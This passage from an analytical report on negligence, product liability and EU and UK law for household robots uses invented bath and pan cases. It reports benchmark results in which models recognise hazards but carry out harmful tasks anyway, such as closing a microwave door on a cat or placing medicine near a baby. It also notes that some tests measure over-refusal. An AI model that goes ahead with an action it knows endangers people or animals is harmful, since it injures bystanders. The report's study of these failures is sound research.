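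Under one of the shorter constitutions, a robot should seek clarification when an instruction is unclear, so it would ask how hot the bath should be. It should look for potential problems "related to my tasks", but a pan on the stove is unrelated to fetching laundry. The robot should also share safety reminders "when appropriate", which could cover the pan, but "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable", so the engineer still lacks a definition of reasonable conduct.

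Sermanet and colleagues measured how often a model agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. With the best constitution, it agreed 84.3% of the time. Amending another constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%. These scores are out of date because the work relied heavily on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024.

In one question similar to the pan case, a robot chef receives an order to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. The model called this a violation, cited a rule about fire and electrical hazards, and proposed turning off the stove first. But unlike the robot on its way to the laundry, the robot chef received an order that mentioned the stove.

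A short constitution leaves more to the model's judgment. A long, detailed one held up better when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad. They do not recommend one constitution for everybody, because laws and customs differ. They also warn against using theirs where people need safety guarantees. A constitution helps little if an attacker can tamper with the robot's cameras. The researchers propose an independent "safety brain" that would approve each instruction before the robot moves, but they had not built it.

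A written definition appeals to families mainly because anyone can read it. A parent who sees that it has no rule about stoves can ask for one, which would be impossible if the rules existed only in the model's training.

### What people call reasonable

A manufacturer could collect people's judgments of many situations and train the model to match them, without drafting a definition. The manufacturer would then need to know what people mean by "reasonable".

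*How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) tested whether people use "reasonable" to mean average, ideal or something in between. In the first experiment, 48 people gave a reasonable figure for 20 quantities, such as the calories a person eats in a day. Tobia compared their answers with other people's estimates of the average and the ideal. The reasonable figure fell between the two for 17 of the 20 quantities, and for 18 when another 59 people answered as if they were on a jury.

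A third experiment, with 217 people, used 13 quantities that matter in law, such as the number of days someone may take to accept a contract. For 11 of them, the reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal. Among people who answered with a legal setting in mind, the ideal predicted the reasonable figure better than the average did, but both helped predict it. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that the evidence still favours this in-between standard. The evidence counts against the view that people instinctively weigh costs and benefits, as in the Hand formula.

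The finding is useful to a designer but can also mislead one. Suppose people leave hot oil alone for four minutes on average and think the ideal is zero. Two minutes would fit Tobia's pattern but would still be careless with a toddler in the room. Courts guard against this by not treating common practice as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner defended the lack of a reliable radio as common practice. Judge Hand, who later wrote the Hand formula, replied that a whole trade may lag behind, and that some precautions are so important that omitting them is not excused even if everyone does it.

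English lawyers traditionally call the reasonable person the man on the Clapham omnibus. In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency*, a 2014 UK Supreme Court case, Lord Reed said that evidence of what actual passengers would have done is irrelevant, because the court applies a legal standard. A manufacturer that surveyed 10,000 people and trained its robot on their judgments could not settle a case by producing the survey.

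Jurors also have to imagine a reasonable person before they can compare the defendant with one. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg gave people 11 fictional cases and asked which of the defendant's features a reasonable person in the same situation would share. Participants chose 59% of the features. When asked which would differ, they chose only 6%, nearly all of them actions. They tended to keep features that seemed normal and change those that seemed both abnormal and within the defendant's control.

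That method is hard to apply to a household robot, because few jurors know what is normal for one. It may still help the toddler in the pan case. One of the fictional defendants shot her abusive husband, and participants most wanted to change her failure to seek help after an earlier hospital visit. So people will pick out a failure to act, at least when a human is the one who failed.

Training on people's judgments has another problem. Wu and colleagues note that knowing an action's outcome affects how reasonable it seems. Someone who labels a video of a robot passing a pan may see nothing wrong, while a juror who has seen photographs of the resulting burn probably will. The legal test is whether the action was reasonable beforehand, so labels from people who do not know the outcome are the better guide. A manufacturer should still expect a jury to be harsher than its labellers.

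### Asking models what is reasonable

Language models have learned from so much human writing that they may have picked up the standard without special training. Patel and colleagues tested this in September 2026. They asked 500 people 25 questions with numerical answers, including Tobia's 13 legal quantities. About half the people said what number would be reasonable, and the rest said what would be ideal. The researchers asked 26 models the "reasonable" version of each question 20 times and told them to answer without explaining. The models came from six companies and dated from 2024 or 2025.

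Most of the models' answers fell within the range of human answers. They were significantly higher or lower than people's on 19 questions, but the difference was large on only four. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 questions, usually because the models' answers varied less than people's. For example, when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, nearly all the models answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues observe that the models treated a standard as a rule.

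One survey question was how many hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone. A typical person's answer was two hours away from the median human answer. At least half of the models' answers were the same number, and the models tended to allow somewhat longer than people did. If household robots were this uniform, they would apply the same standard for when a child needs an adult in thousands of homes, including homes where that standard is wrong.

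The models also leaned towards companies and the government on several questions.

| Question | Middle human answer | Middle model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a car manufacturer's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Time an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
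| Time the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

Patel and colleagues write that no middle answer was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with a ninefold gap on detention. The first row matters most for household agents because a company that asked a model how much to spend on safety could get an answer a third as large as the one ordinary people would give. However, the researchers did not design their questions to detect a bias toward companies, and the three questions about companies cannot establish one.

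The tilt towards particular groups of people was much smaller. On a measure of similarity across all 25 questions, the models scored 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women. They were also closer to white people, people aged 45 or over and people with degrees. The widest gap was for education, with scores of 0.706 for people with degrees and 0.687 for people without. The human groups differed significantly from each other on only three questions.

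None of this shows how a model would behave in a kitchen. A sensible parent would want to know whether the 12-year-old can use the stove, whether a younger brother is at home and whether a neighbour is in. The researchers acknowledge that they left such details out of the question to get answers they could compare. Numerical answers also don't test whether a model can see a hazard or respond to it in time. A model could correctly state how long a pan may stay unattended and still fail to notice that one has been left on the stove.

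### Yao's "Reasonable Agent"

Yao avoids defining reasonable behaviour and lists features an agent must have. The duty falls on the developer, and there are four requirements:

- **Confirmation before high-risk acts.** Before an irreversible or otherwise high-risk act, the agent describes it and waits for a yes.
- **Visible uncertainty.** When someone may rely on its advice, the agent shows how sure it is and where the information came from.
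- **Checks during the task.** The agent regularly verifies that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
- **Tamper-evident logs.** The company keeps records of instructions, approvals and actions in a form that reveals any later change.

Yao notes that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already stop for approval before certain commands. They stop for technical risks such as network access, and Yao wants agents to stop before legally significant steps too, such as a large payment or an act that could harm someone else.

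The list works better on one of the invented cases than on the other.

| Requirement | Bath case | Pan case |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The agent asks whether 46°C is all right | The robot plans no risky act, so it asks nothing |
| Visible uncertainty | It shows that it is guessing what "toasty" means | It gives no advice, so it has no uncertainty to show |
| Checks during the task | It compares the filling bath with the request | The laundry trip is going to plan |
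| Logs | The record shows the temperature it aimed for | The record shows an ordinary trip past the stove |

Even in the bath case, confirmation helps only if the person answering knows that 46°C is too hot for a frail bather. Yao wants the agent to compare its progress with the user's goal during the task, but a dangerously hot bath may meet the goal of "nice and toasty". The agent has to check separately that the water is within a safe temperature limit.

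An owner might also tire of the questions and tell the agent to run baths without asking. Yao would assign the owner more of the fault if that choice was informed and specific, but would not excuse every risky act that followed. The choice should count for even less here, because the person in the bath may not have made it.

In the pan case, the robot could meet all four requirements and the child would still be burned, because an agent cannot ask for confirmation about a danger it has not noticed. Yao could answer that the checks may include an outside evaluator, which might watch for hazards. But then the developer would have to show that the evaluator works, and a court could no longer settle the matter by finding that the feature exists.

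That would remove the list's main advantage. Yao argues that judges and juries lack the machine-learning expertise to assess an AI's outputs, but can see whether a developer built a confirmation step. This is persuasive for an agent that negotiates contracts, but in a home the output is often easier to assess than the safeguard. Any juror can tell that 50°C is too hot for a bath, while judging whether a confirmation screen was adequate may take an expert.

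### The kind of mistake

A list of features doesn't specify how an agent that has them should behave. AI researchers mostly count errors. As part of the case for a reasonable person standard, Rane wants them also to study what kind of errors a model makes, and whether a person could understand those errors, work around them and limit the damage. A family can live with a robot that runs a lukewarm bath every night more easily than with one that runs a scalding bath once a year, even though the first robot makes more mistakes.

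Rane treats intelligence and reasonableness as separate qualities that people can have in different amounts, so more capable models won't necessarily be more careful.

The standard also helps with vague requests. In *Embry v Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods* (1907), an employee threatened to quit unless the company renewed his contract. Its president told him to go ahead and not to worry, but later claimed he had promised nothing. The court held the company to what a reasonable listener would have understood. That was contract law, but a tester could similarly ask what a reasonable helper would understand by a "nice and toasty" bath for someone who is 85.

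Rane admits that ideas of reasonable behaviour from one place do not always apply in another. A system built in an American laboratory to spot poachers in African parks might mistake farmers protecting their livestock for poachers. Expectations also differ between homes. In some families a 12-year-old cooks dinner every night, and a robot that raised the alarm each time would be useless to them.

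### Knowing the danger and doing the task anyway

A model's answers are weak evidence of its conduct. In the most informative test of household hazards so far, *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of a simulated robot arm and told it to close a microwave while a cat was in the door's path. The model said this was risky when they only asked about it, but when it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, then closed the door and hit the cat.

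The researchers built 91 hazardous scenes from British housing guidance, international guides on product safety, and home-insurance surveys. The hazards include fire, hot objects, poisoning and electricity. In these scenes, doing the task always causes the harm, so the right response is to refuse. Another 12 scenes are safe and test whether a model refuses too much. Each model received three wordings of every hazardous instruction, for 273 attempts per model, and a program checked the simulation for harm.

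The table gives results for six of the 12 general-purpose models. In the remaining attempts, the model failed without causing harm.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
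| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% |

GPT-6 Luna is faster and cheaper than Astra, and Chang and colleagues think such models are more likely to control robots in practice. Luna recognised almost every danger but still caused harm in nearly two thirds of its attempts. Gemma looks fairly safe only because it lacked the skill to finish most tasks.

The specialised vision-language-action models almost never refrained from acting. Extra training on harmless tasks made one of them, π0.5, better at the work and raised its rate of harm from 19.0% to 34.6%. Manufacturers are working hard to make robots more capable, and this result suggests that improving capability alone could make them more dangerous.

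The researchers also sorted the 1,224 harmful attempts by the short notes the models wrote as they worked. In 48.7%, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In 26.2%, it mentioned them but showed no sign of seeing a danger, and in 16.3% it saw a danger and went ahead. In the rest, it misread the scene. The models did worst with poisoning, causing harm in 61.1% of those attempts. A typical poisoning task was to put a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. Claude Fable 5.2 once placed medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guarded against a collision but overlooked the risk of poisoning.

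Asking the models to reason in writing before they acted made almost no difference, but reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut the overall rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. A jury would expect a manufacturer to have tried an instruction that is easy to add and prevents some injuries.

These results come from a simulator that does not model heat, so a "burn" means only that an object reached a dangerous position. The researchers also set the models to low reasoning effort and did not mention safety in their general instructions. A finished product should do better. But a manufacturer could not show reasonable care just by proving that its model answers questions about hot pans correctly.

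### Refusing, noticing and acting in time

Refusing a dangerous order is the easiest of these abilities to test, but it has little to do with the invented bath and pan cases, where nobody gave an order that sounded dangerous. According to Chang and colleagues, SafeAgentBench and AGENTSAFE have agents carry out hazardous instructions in a simulated home, but the wording of the instructions already reveals the harm. In their new test, models refused 37.4% of the time when the original instruction stated the harm and 18.2% of the time when only the picture revealed it.

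**Noticing.** *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) updates Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests with written scenarios and videos of injuries, based on reports from about 100 American hospitals. The tests also check whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot's body. *ARC* (2026), a paper on robot governance, reports that every leading model broke such limits at least 30% of the time and that the models understood text better than video. Those models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old.

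Newer models still make many mistakes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand a hazard and choose a safe response. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the existing models compared, making fully correct decisions on 56.1% of the 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 61.5% of the 540 tasks that unfold over time.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can spot a robot's unsafe actions in videos. It covers six areas of the home, including the bathroom but not the kitchen. A model that is good at spotting unsafe actions could monitor the model that controls the robot. *HomeGuard* (2026) proposes a safeguard model of this kind to identify risks that depend on the surroundings.

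**Acting in time.** IS-Bench comes closer to everyday care because it covers tasks that can be finished safely, such as by turning off the burner after cooking, but the danger still comes from the robot's own work. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, every hazard is in view from the start, so none appears midway, as when a toddler walks in. 88% of the refusals came before the arm had moved. The models were also told not to touch anything unrelated to the task, so switching off somebody else's burner would have broken their instructions.

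A manufacturer may also have to choose between a robot that reacts quickly and one that understands what it sees better. *ARC* reports that small models running on the robot itself scored lower on the ASIMOV tests than large models in a data centre. But sending images to a data centre takes time and depends on the home's internet connection.

None of these tests reproduces the pan case, but it would be easy to stage. An examiner sends the robot through a kitchen to fetch the laundry, without mentioning the hot pan on the stove or the child-sized dummy beside it. In some runs the pan is cold or the dummy is behind a gate, so a robot that raises the alarm every time also fails. In others the dummy rolls in from the next room. The examiner records what the robot does and how many seconds it takes. People who don't know how each run ended then compare the robot's conduct with what a careful adult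 would have done.

Staging the danger also means testers don't have to wait for a rare event, so they can get useful results from hundreds of runs instead of hundreds of thousands of cooking sessions. If the robot handled 300 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate in that setting would probably be below 1%. It could still ignore nearly one pan in a hundred, and it might do worse in a kitchen with poor light and laundry on the floor.

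## Product liability and its relation to negligence

A manufacturer that stages the pan test 300 times and fixes every failure has good evidence that it took care, but that evidence may not help it much under product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. The claimant has to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer's care is irrelevant for some defects, but for others a jury weighs almost the same factors as in a negligence claim.

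American product liability grew partly out of the difficulty of proving carelessness. In *Escola v Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court wanted the company to pay without proof of negligence, and wrote, in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, that an injured person "can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process". His court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, and most other states followed.

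### Three kinds of defect

| Defect | What the claimant must show | In the bath case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | This unit departs from its own design, however careful the factory was | Nothing obvious, since every tap and valve works as designed |
| Design | The whole product line is unsafe | The agent has no limit on water temperature |
| Warning | Better instructions or warnings would have reduced the danger | The manual never tells anyone to test the water |

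A badly fitted sensor in one robot would be a manufacturing defect, and the manufacturer would be liable even if its inspections were excellent. A model that overheats a bath looks more like a design defect, because every robot of that type runs the same model. The resident's lawyer might still argue that it is a manufacturing defect, since the model also departs from what the manufacturer intended.

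The warning claim is possible but difficult, because the resident would have to show that somebody would have followed the warning. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often ease this burden by presuming that people heed warnings. Even so, a warning in the manual is a poor substitute for a temperature limit, since under the Restatement (Third) a warning does not excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed the danger out.

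### Two tests for a design defect

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors can decide without expert testimony that an ordinary consumer would not expect a robot to run a scalding bath. The test is harder to apply to a bath at 46°C, because some people enjoy water that hot. It also starts from the buyer's point of view, and Ramakrishnan warns that courts can overlook injured people who did not buy the product. A frail resident, for example, may expect a cooler bath than the relative who bought the robot.

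The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. In many states, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the manufacturer could feasibly have sold. The resident could propose a valve that limits the water temperature, or a 44°C limit in the software.

California accepts either test and makes the risk-utility test easier for claimants. According to the jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, once the claimant proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design.

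### Judging the design and judging the act

Those factors are close to the Hand formula's burden, probability and loss. But the jury applies them to the design, across all the baths the agent will run, rather than to the one bath that hurt someone.

The hypothetical $100 valve is worth fitting if the agent would otherwise cause more than one serious scald in 5.4 million baths. If the agent would scald someone once in a million baths, leaving out the valve is a design defect. If it would scald someone only once in ten million baths, the valve prevents just $54 of harm over its life, and the design passes the risk-utility test without it. Yet the one scalding bath is just as bad, and it would still fail a test of the agent's conduct because no careful helper would have run it. The resident's lawyer would do better to propose the software limit instead, which costs almost nothing.

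Under California's negligence instruction, the jury considers how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Ramakrishnan prefers this question for AI because it directs attention to the company's work. Telling an agent in its system prompt to please its user above all is plausibly a design choice. But much of a model's behaviour comes from training, an automated search that nobody designs in detail. If an agent has a hidden tendency to overheat baths, and a week of tests would have revealed it, the useful question is how much testing the company should have done, which asking about an "alternative design" addresses only indirectly.

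A claimant can often plead both negligence and a design defect, but the two claims are hard to separate. In *Lambert v General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court held that a jury could not find both that a vehicle's design was free of defects and that the company had designed it negligently.

### Whether software is a product

A robot is clearly a product, and its built-in software will probably count as part of that product. It is less clear whether software supplied alone, such as an app that controls a home's heating and taps, is a product.

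Ramakrishnan considers it unsettled in the United States whether software is a product. In 2025 a Missouri appeal court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one, and a federal judge in Florida held the same of a chatbot in an early ruling in *Garcia v Character Technologies*. In 2023 a California trial court had ruled that social media platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against them continue. If a court treated the home-control app as a service, the injured resident would likewise have to prove carelessness.

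American product liability also requires a sale or some similar distribution. In *Price v Shell Oil* (1970), California extended it to firms that lease out goods, so a firm that rents out household robots could face strict liability. A firm that charges by the hour and sends a worker with the robot could argue that it sells a cleaning service rather than a product. Ramakrishnan gives other examples of conduct that product liability misses, such as staff failing to monitor how people use a model. If a robot company's employee ignores an alert from a family's kitchen, the robot may have no defect, and the family's claim is in negligence.

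### Updates after the sale

Suppose a robot runs "toasty" baths at 40°C for a year, until an update to its model makes it choose 50°C. American courts traditionally judge a product as it was when the company sold it, and this robot was safe at that point. The resident could argue that the update is a new product, but that again raises the question of whether software is a product. A negligence claim would be simpler, because the company chose to send the update and could have tested it on a bath first.

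A harder case is a company that learns its robots overheat baths and sends no fix. Under the Restatement (Third), a seller must warn its customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so, but it generally has no duty to recall or repair the product unless a regulator orders it to. That rule suits products like toasters, which are expensive to trace and collect, but courts should expect more of a manufacturer that can repair all its robots overnight.

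Ingold points out that American safety regulation also assumes that products stay much the same after they leave the factory. Ingold would let robot manufacturers get advance approval for categories of model updates, as the US Food and Drug Administration already does for medical software. For household agents, the approval would need to depend on tests of ordinary chores, since a change meant to improve conversation could also change what the agent understands by "toasty".

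### The European directive

The European Union has rules for both kinds of update. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day. The directive defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A recital treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes.

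Product liability is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. For example, a robot might learn from one family that "toasty" means 46°C and then run a bath at that temperature for a frail visitor. It could be defective even though it learned this after leaving the factory. However, a robot is not defective merely because a better or safer product exists.

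The manufacturer of the finished agent and the supplier of a defective component, such as the model, are both liable. The injured person can recover full compensation from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as Unitree is, the importer is liable too. A company that substantially modifies a robot without the manufacturer's consent and then sells it counts as its manufacturer.

Under the directive, a toddler burned by a defective robot should recover in full from the manufacturer, even if a parent was also at fault. Unlike several liability in the United States, the directive does not let a third party's fault reduce what the manufacturer owes. The injured person's own fault can reduce compensation, as can the fault of somebody for whom that person is responsible, but a toddler is not responsible for a parent. National law may let the manufacturer claim a contribution from the parent.

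**Evidence.** Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

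The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. Water at 60°C in an older person's bath looks like an obvious malfunction, but at 46°C the company could reply that the agent did what somebody asked.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the cause was software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and was within its control. Control includes the ability to send updates. The company whose robot changed from 40°C to 50°C would therefore be liable, and so would the company that never sent a fix.

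The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. This defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. It should fail for any error that a few hundred trial baths would reveal. A failure that appears once in ten million baths is a harder case, and opaque models may produce many such failures.

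### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to an October press release from the coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky complains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

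A directive does not normally bind private companies until a state turns it into national law, so someone injured by a new robot in a country that is late in doing so may have to rely on the old law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ. Finland allows no defence based on the state of knowledge, whereas Germany keeps it for most products, so a case over the once-in-ten-million scald could be decided differently in Helsinki and Berlin. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals would let a court presume a defect when the claimant faces less than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive.

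National law still governs claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the older European rules. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland has to adopt the new directive even though it is outside the EU. From 9 December, a resident scalded in Northern Ireland could therefore have a stronger claim than one scalded in Great Britain.

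The 1987 Act makes producers strictly liable if a product is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect". It covers goods and electricity, so it clearly covers a robot but may not cover an app supplied alone. A producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. This defence could defeat a claim about a later update and leave the resident to prove negligence.

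English judges have disagreed about how far care and cost matter in deciding whether a product is defective. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The judge held that the infected blood was defective and refused to consider whether anybody could have avoided the infection. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), about a broken hip implant, the judge thought a design's risks, benefits and costs could all be relevant. A scalding bath is enough to show a defect under the approach in *A*, but under *Wilkes* the court may also consider what a valve would have cost and whether it had drawbacks.

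The Law Commission of England and Wales has been reviewing the 1987 Act since 2025, including its treatment of software and AI. Of the possible changes, a rule on updates like the European one would most help people who live with household agents.

### The case for strict liability

Traynor's point about the bottle applies more strongly to a robot. A resident scalded by one cannot inspect its training data and may not know which company made the model. The manufacturer chose the robot's sensors and limits, and it can spread the cost of injuries over everyone who buys the robot.

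*Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) describes how courts made airlines pay for autopilot accidents, while manufacturers rarely paid. The manufacturers wrote careful disclaimers and fought claims hard. Federal approval made it difficult to argue that a risk was foreseeable, and pilots had a duty to take over if the autopilot became unsafe. A robot company could copy much of this defense by telling owners to supervise every chore, even though families lack the trained pilots and ample insurance that airlines have.

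The main objection, which Abbott shares, is that strict liability could discourage machines that are safer than people. Guerra and colleagues think that in an extreme case the wrong liability rule could end technological progress. In the European Parliament's debate about bringing back AI liability rules, a Green member answered such concerns by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

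The stricter rule may add only a modest cost. The manufacturer of the hypothetical cooking agent A would pay 12 cents a session to cover all 24 injuries the agent caused, compared with three cents to cover only the six that a careful person would have avoided. A family that used the agent every day would therefore pay about $33 more a year. Legal fees and a few very large verdicts would raise that figure, perhaps by a lot, but the extra cost seems unlikely to affect whether someone buys a $20,000 robot.

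### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for claims against companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These companies create large benefits for people who never pay them, so a company that has to pay for all the harm its models cause may hold back useful ones. Negligence avoids this because a jury can consider the wider benefits when deciding what was reasonable.

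This argument is weaker for household robots. Most of the benefit of clean laundry goes to the family that bought the robot, so the manufacturer can charge for it. Relatives and health services may gain when a robot helps an older person stay at home, but their gain is small compared with what people other than the buyer gain from a model that speeds up medical research.

A more troubling problem is that companies that test for dangers create documents that claimants can use against them. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this worse, because proof that the product caused an injury then costs the company more. A manufacturer might respond by keeping less detailed interaction logs. The European disclosure rule only partly addresses this, since a company can disclose only the evidence it has. A legal duty to keep logs would address the problem better than a return to negligence.

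Ramakrishnan also denies that opaque models make negligence unworkable. Courts judge careless drivers without understanding how their brains work, and they can judge a company by its tests, its release decisions and its accident rates. When causation is very hard to prove, courts often relax the rules for a claimant with strong evidence of carelessness. This is a fair reply to the claim that negligence is impossible, though the resident still has to pay for experts and wait for the documents.

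The defence is qualified, since Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for especially alarming behaviour. This could reasonably include filling an older person's bath with scalding water.

### Rewarding compliance

Ingold proposes that a company that complied with an established safety framework before the accident would face only negligence claims, while one that did not would face strict liability. The framework would set stricter requirements for riskier devices, in four tiers that run from smart speakers and other stationary assistants to vacuums, robots with arms, and humanoids in care settings.

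The incentive is sensible, but Ingold accepts that it works only once somebody has defined compliance for each tier. The tiers also depend heavily on the machine's body. Software that runs a bath through a smart tap has no arms and never moves, so it might be in the lowest tier even though it could scald someone. American claimants can also already rely on strict liability for manufacturing defects. If the negligence standard applied to every claim against a compliant company, a person hurt by a badly assembled robot would lose protection they have now.

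### Manufacturer residual liability

Guerra and colleagues propose a different mixture in a companion paper, *Liability for robots II* (2021). Careless robot operators pay for the accidents they cause, and careless victims bear their own losses. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if its robot had no defect. They call this manufacturer residual liability.

The rule is meant for what they call design limitations, when a robot meets a situation nobody foresaw. One of their examples is a self-driving car that has no information that a stretch of road is unusually slippery. They think product liability would not treat that missing information as a flaw. In a home, the equivalent might be a robot that has no information that an old boiler sometimes sends out a burst of very hot water.

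Their economic model explains why the manufacturer should pay for such accidents. Let *r* be its spending on safety research, *w* and *z* how active the operator and the victim are, *p* the probability of an accident given the care both people take, and *L* the loss. The manufacturer's total cost is

$$K = r + \frac{wzpL}{r}$$

Research appears in the denominator because it makes every later use of the robot safer. The total is lowest when one more dollar of research reduces accident costs by one dollar, which happens at $r = \sqrt{wzpL}$. These invented figures are in millions of dollars, with *wzpL* equal to 16.

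| Safety research | Accident losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 |

A manufacturer that pays for both research and accidents spends $4 million on research. One that pays only for research spends as little as it can. Negligence law could in theory require the $4 million, but a court has no good way to find that number. The manufacturer has better information, so a rule that makes it pay for accidents leaves the decision to it.

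Guerra and colleagues also expect the rule to affect prices. In a competitive market, dangerous robots would cost more because their price would include the expected claims. Owners who paid nothing for accidents might use their robots too much, but a manufacturer could charge by use to discourage this. Manufacturers would also have a reason to update or replace old robots, perhaps by leasing them instead of selling them.

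The model leaves out robots that work with no human control, and cases where the operator is also the victim. It would cover the bath case if a daughter asked for the bath and her father was scalded. If neither the daughter nor the father had been careless, the manufacturer would pay.

In the pan case, the owner would bear the whole loss because they were careless, and the manufacturer would bear none. This is a weakness in the model, which depends on the threat of paying to make people careful. Parents already have a stronger reason than money to keep hot oil away from their toddler, and some still leave the kitchen. A manufacturer that pays nothing when owners are careless has little financial reason to build a robot that compensates for their carelessness, which is one of the more useful things a household robot could do.

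The manufacturer would also want proof that the owner was at fault. Guerra and colleagues count this as an advantage, because owners take more care when their fault could be proved. In a home, this would mean using the robot's cameras to collect evidence against the family that bought it.

### Different rules for different harms

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey think a single rule for all AI, such as treating it all as a product, as a service or as immune from liability, would usually be unworkable. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on how the AI is used and the type of harm. Like Ramakrishnan, they think courts can often avoid the black-box problem, because many existing legal tests depend on conduct or results rather than on how a model reached its decision.

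If different liability rules apply to different categories of conduct, the parties will argue about which category applies. A household agent can cook, give advice and unlock the front door in the same hour, and each side would choose the category that helps it. Still, a fairly simple division would suit most injuries at home. The manufacturer should be strictly liable when its agent creates a hazard that injures someone, because it chose what the agent can do and the injured person can seldom prove how it made that choice. Negligence should apply to the people around the agent, such as owners and remote operators.

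Negligence should also govern hazards that the agent finds but did not create, at least for now. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would have to pay for injuries from any household danger the agent passed, even if the agent had acted with reasonable care.

### What is left for a reasonable-agent test

Under strict liability, a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that its agent behaved reasonably. An agent that relies on a badly calibrated sensor may be acting as a careful helper would, but the robot is still defective. Guerra and colleagues' rule would make the agent's conduct matter even less, because the manufacturer pays whenever the people involved were careful.

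The comparison can still help the injured person. Courts have to interpret phrases such as "entitled to expect" and "obvious malfunction", and few people have lived with a robot long enough to have settled expectations of one. So a court will probably ask what a careful person would have done with the same information. If no careful adult would have run that bath, the resident has a good argument that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

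The test matters most in the pan case, because strict liability still requires proof of a defect. Under the directive, a court considers whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. This would count against a robot sold to watch children, but not against one sold to do laundry. The toddler's lawyer would have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect any robot to call out when it recognises hot oil beside a child. The best argument would be that a person carrying the laundry would have called out.

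## Technical safety standards for service robots and their weight in court

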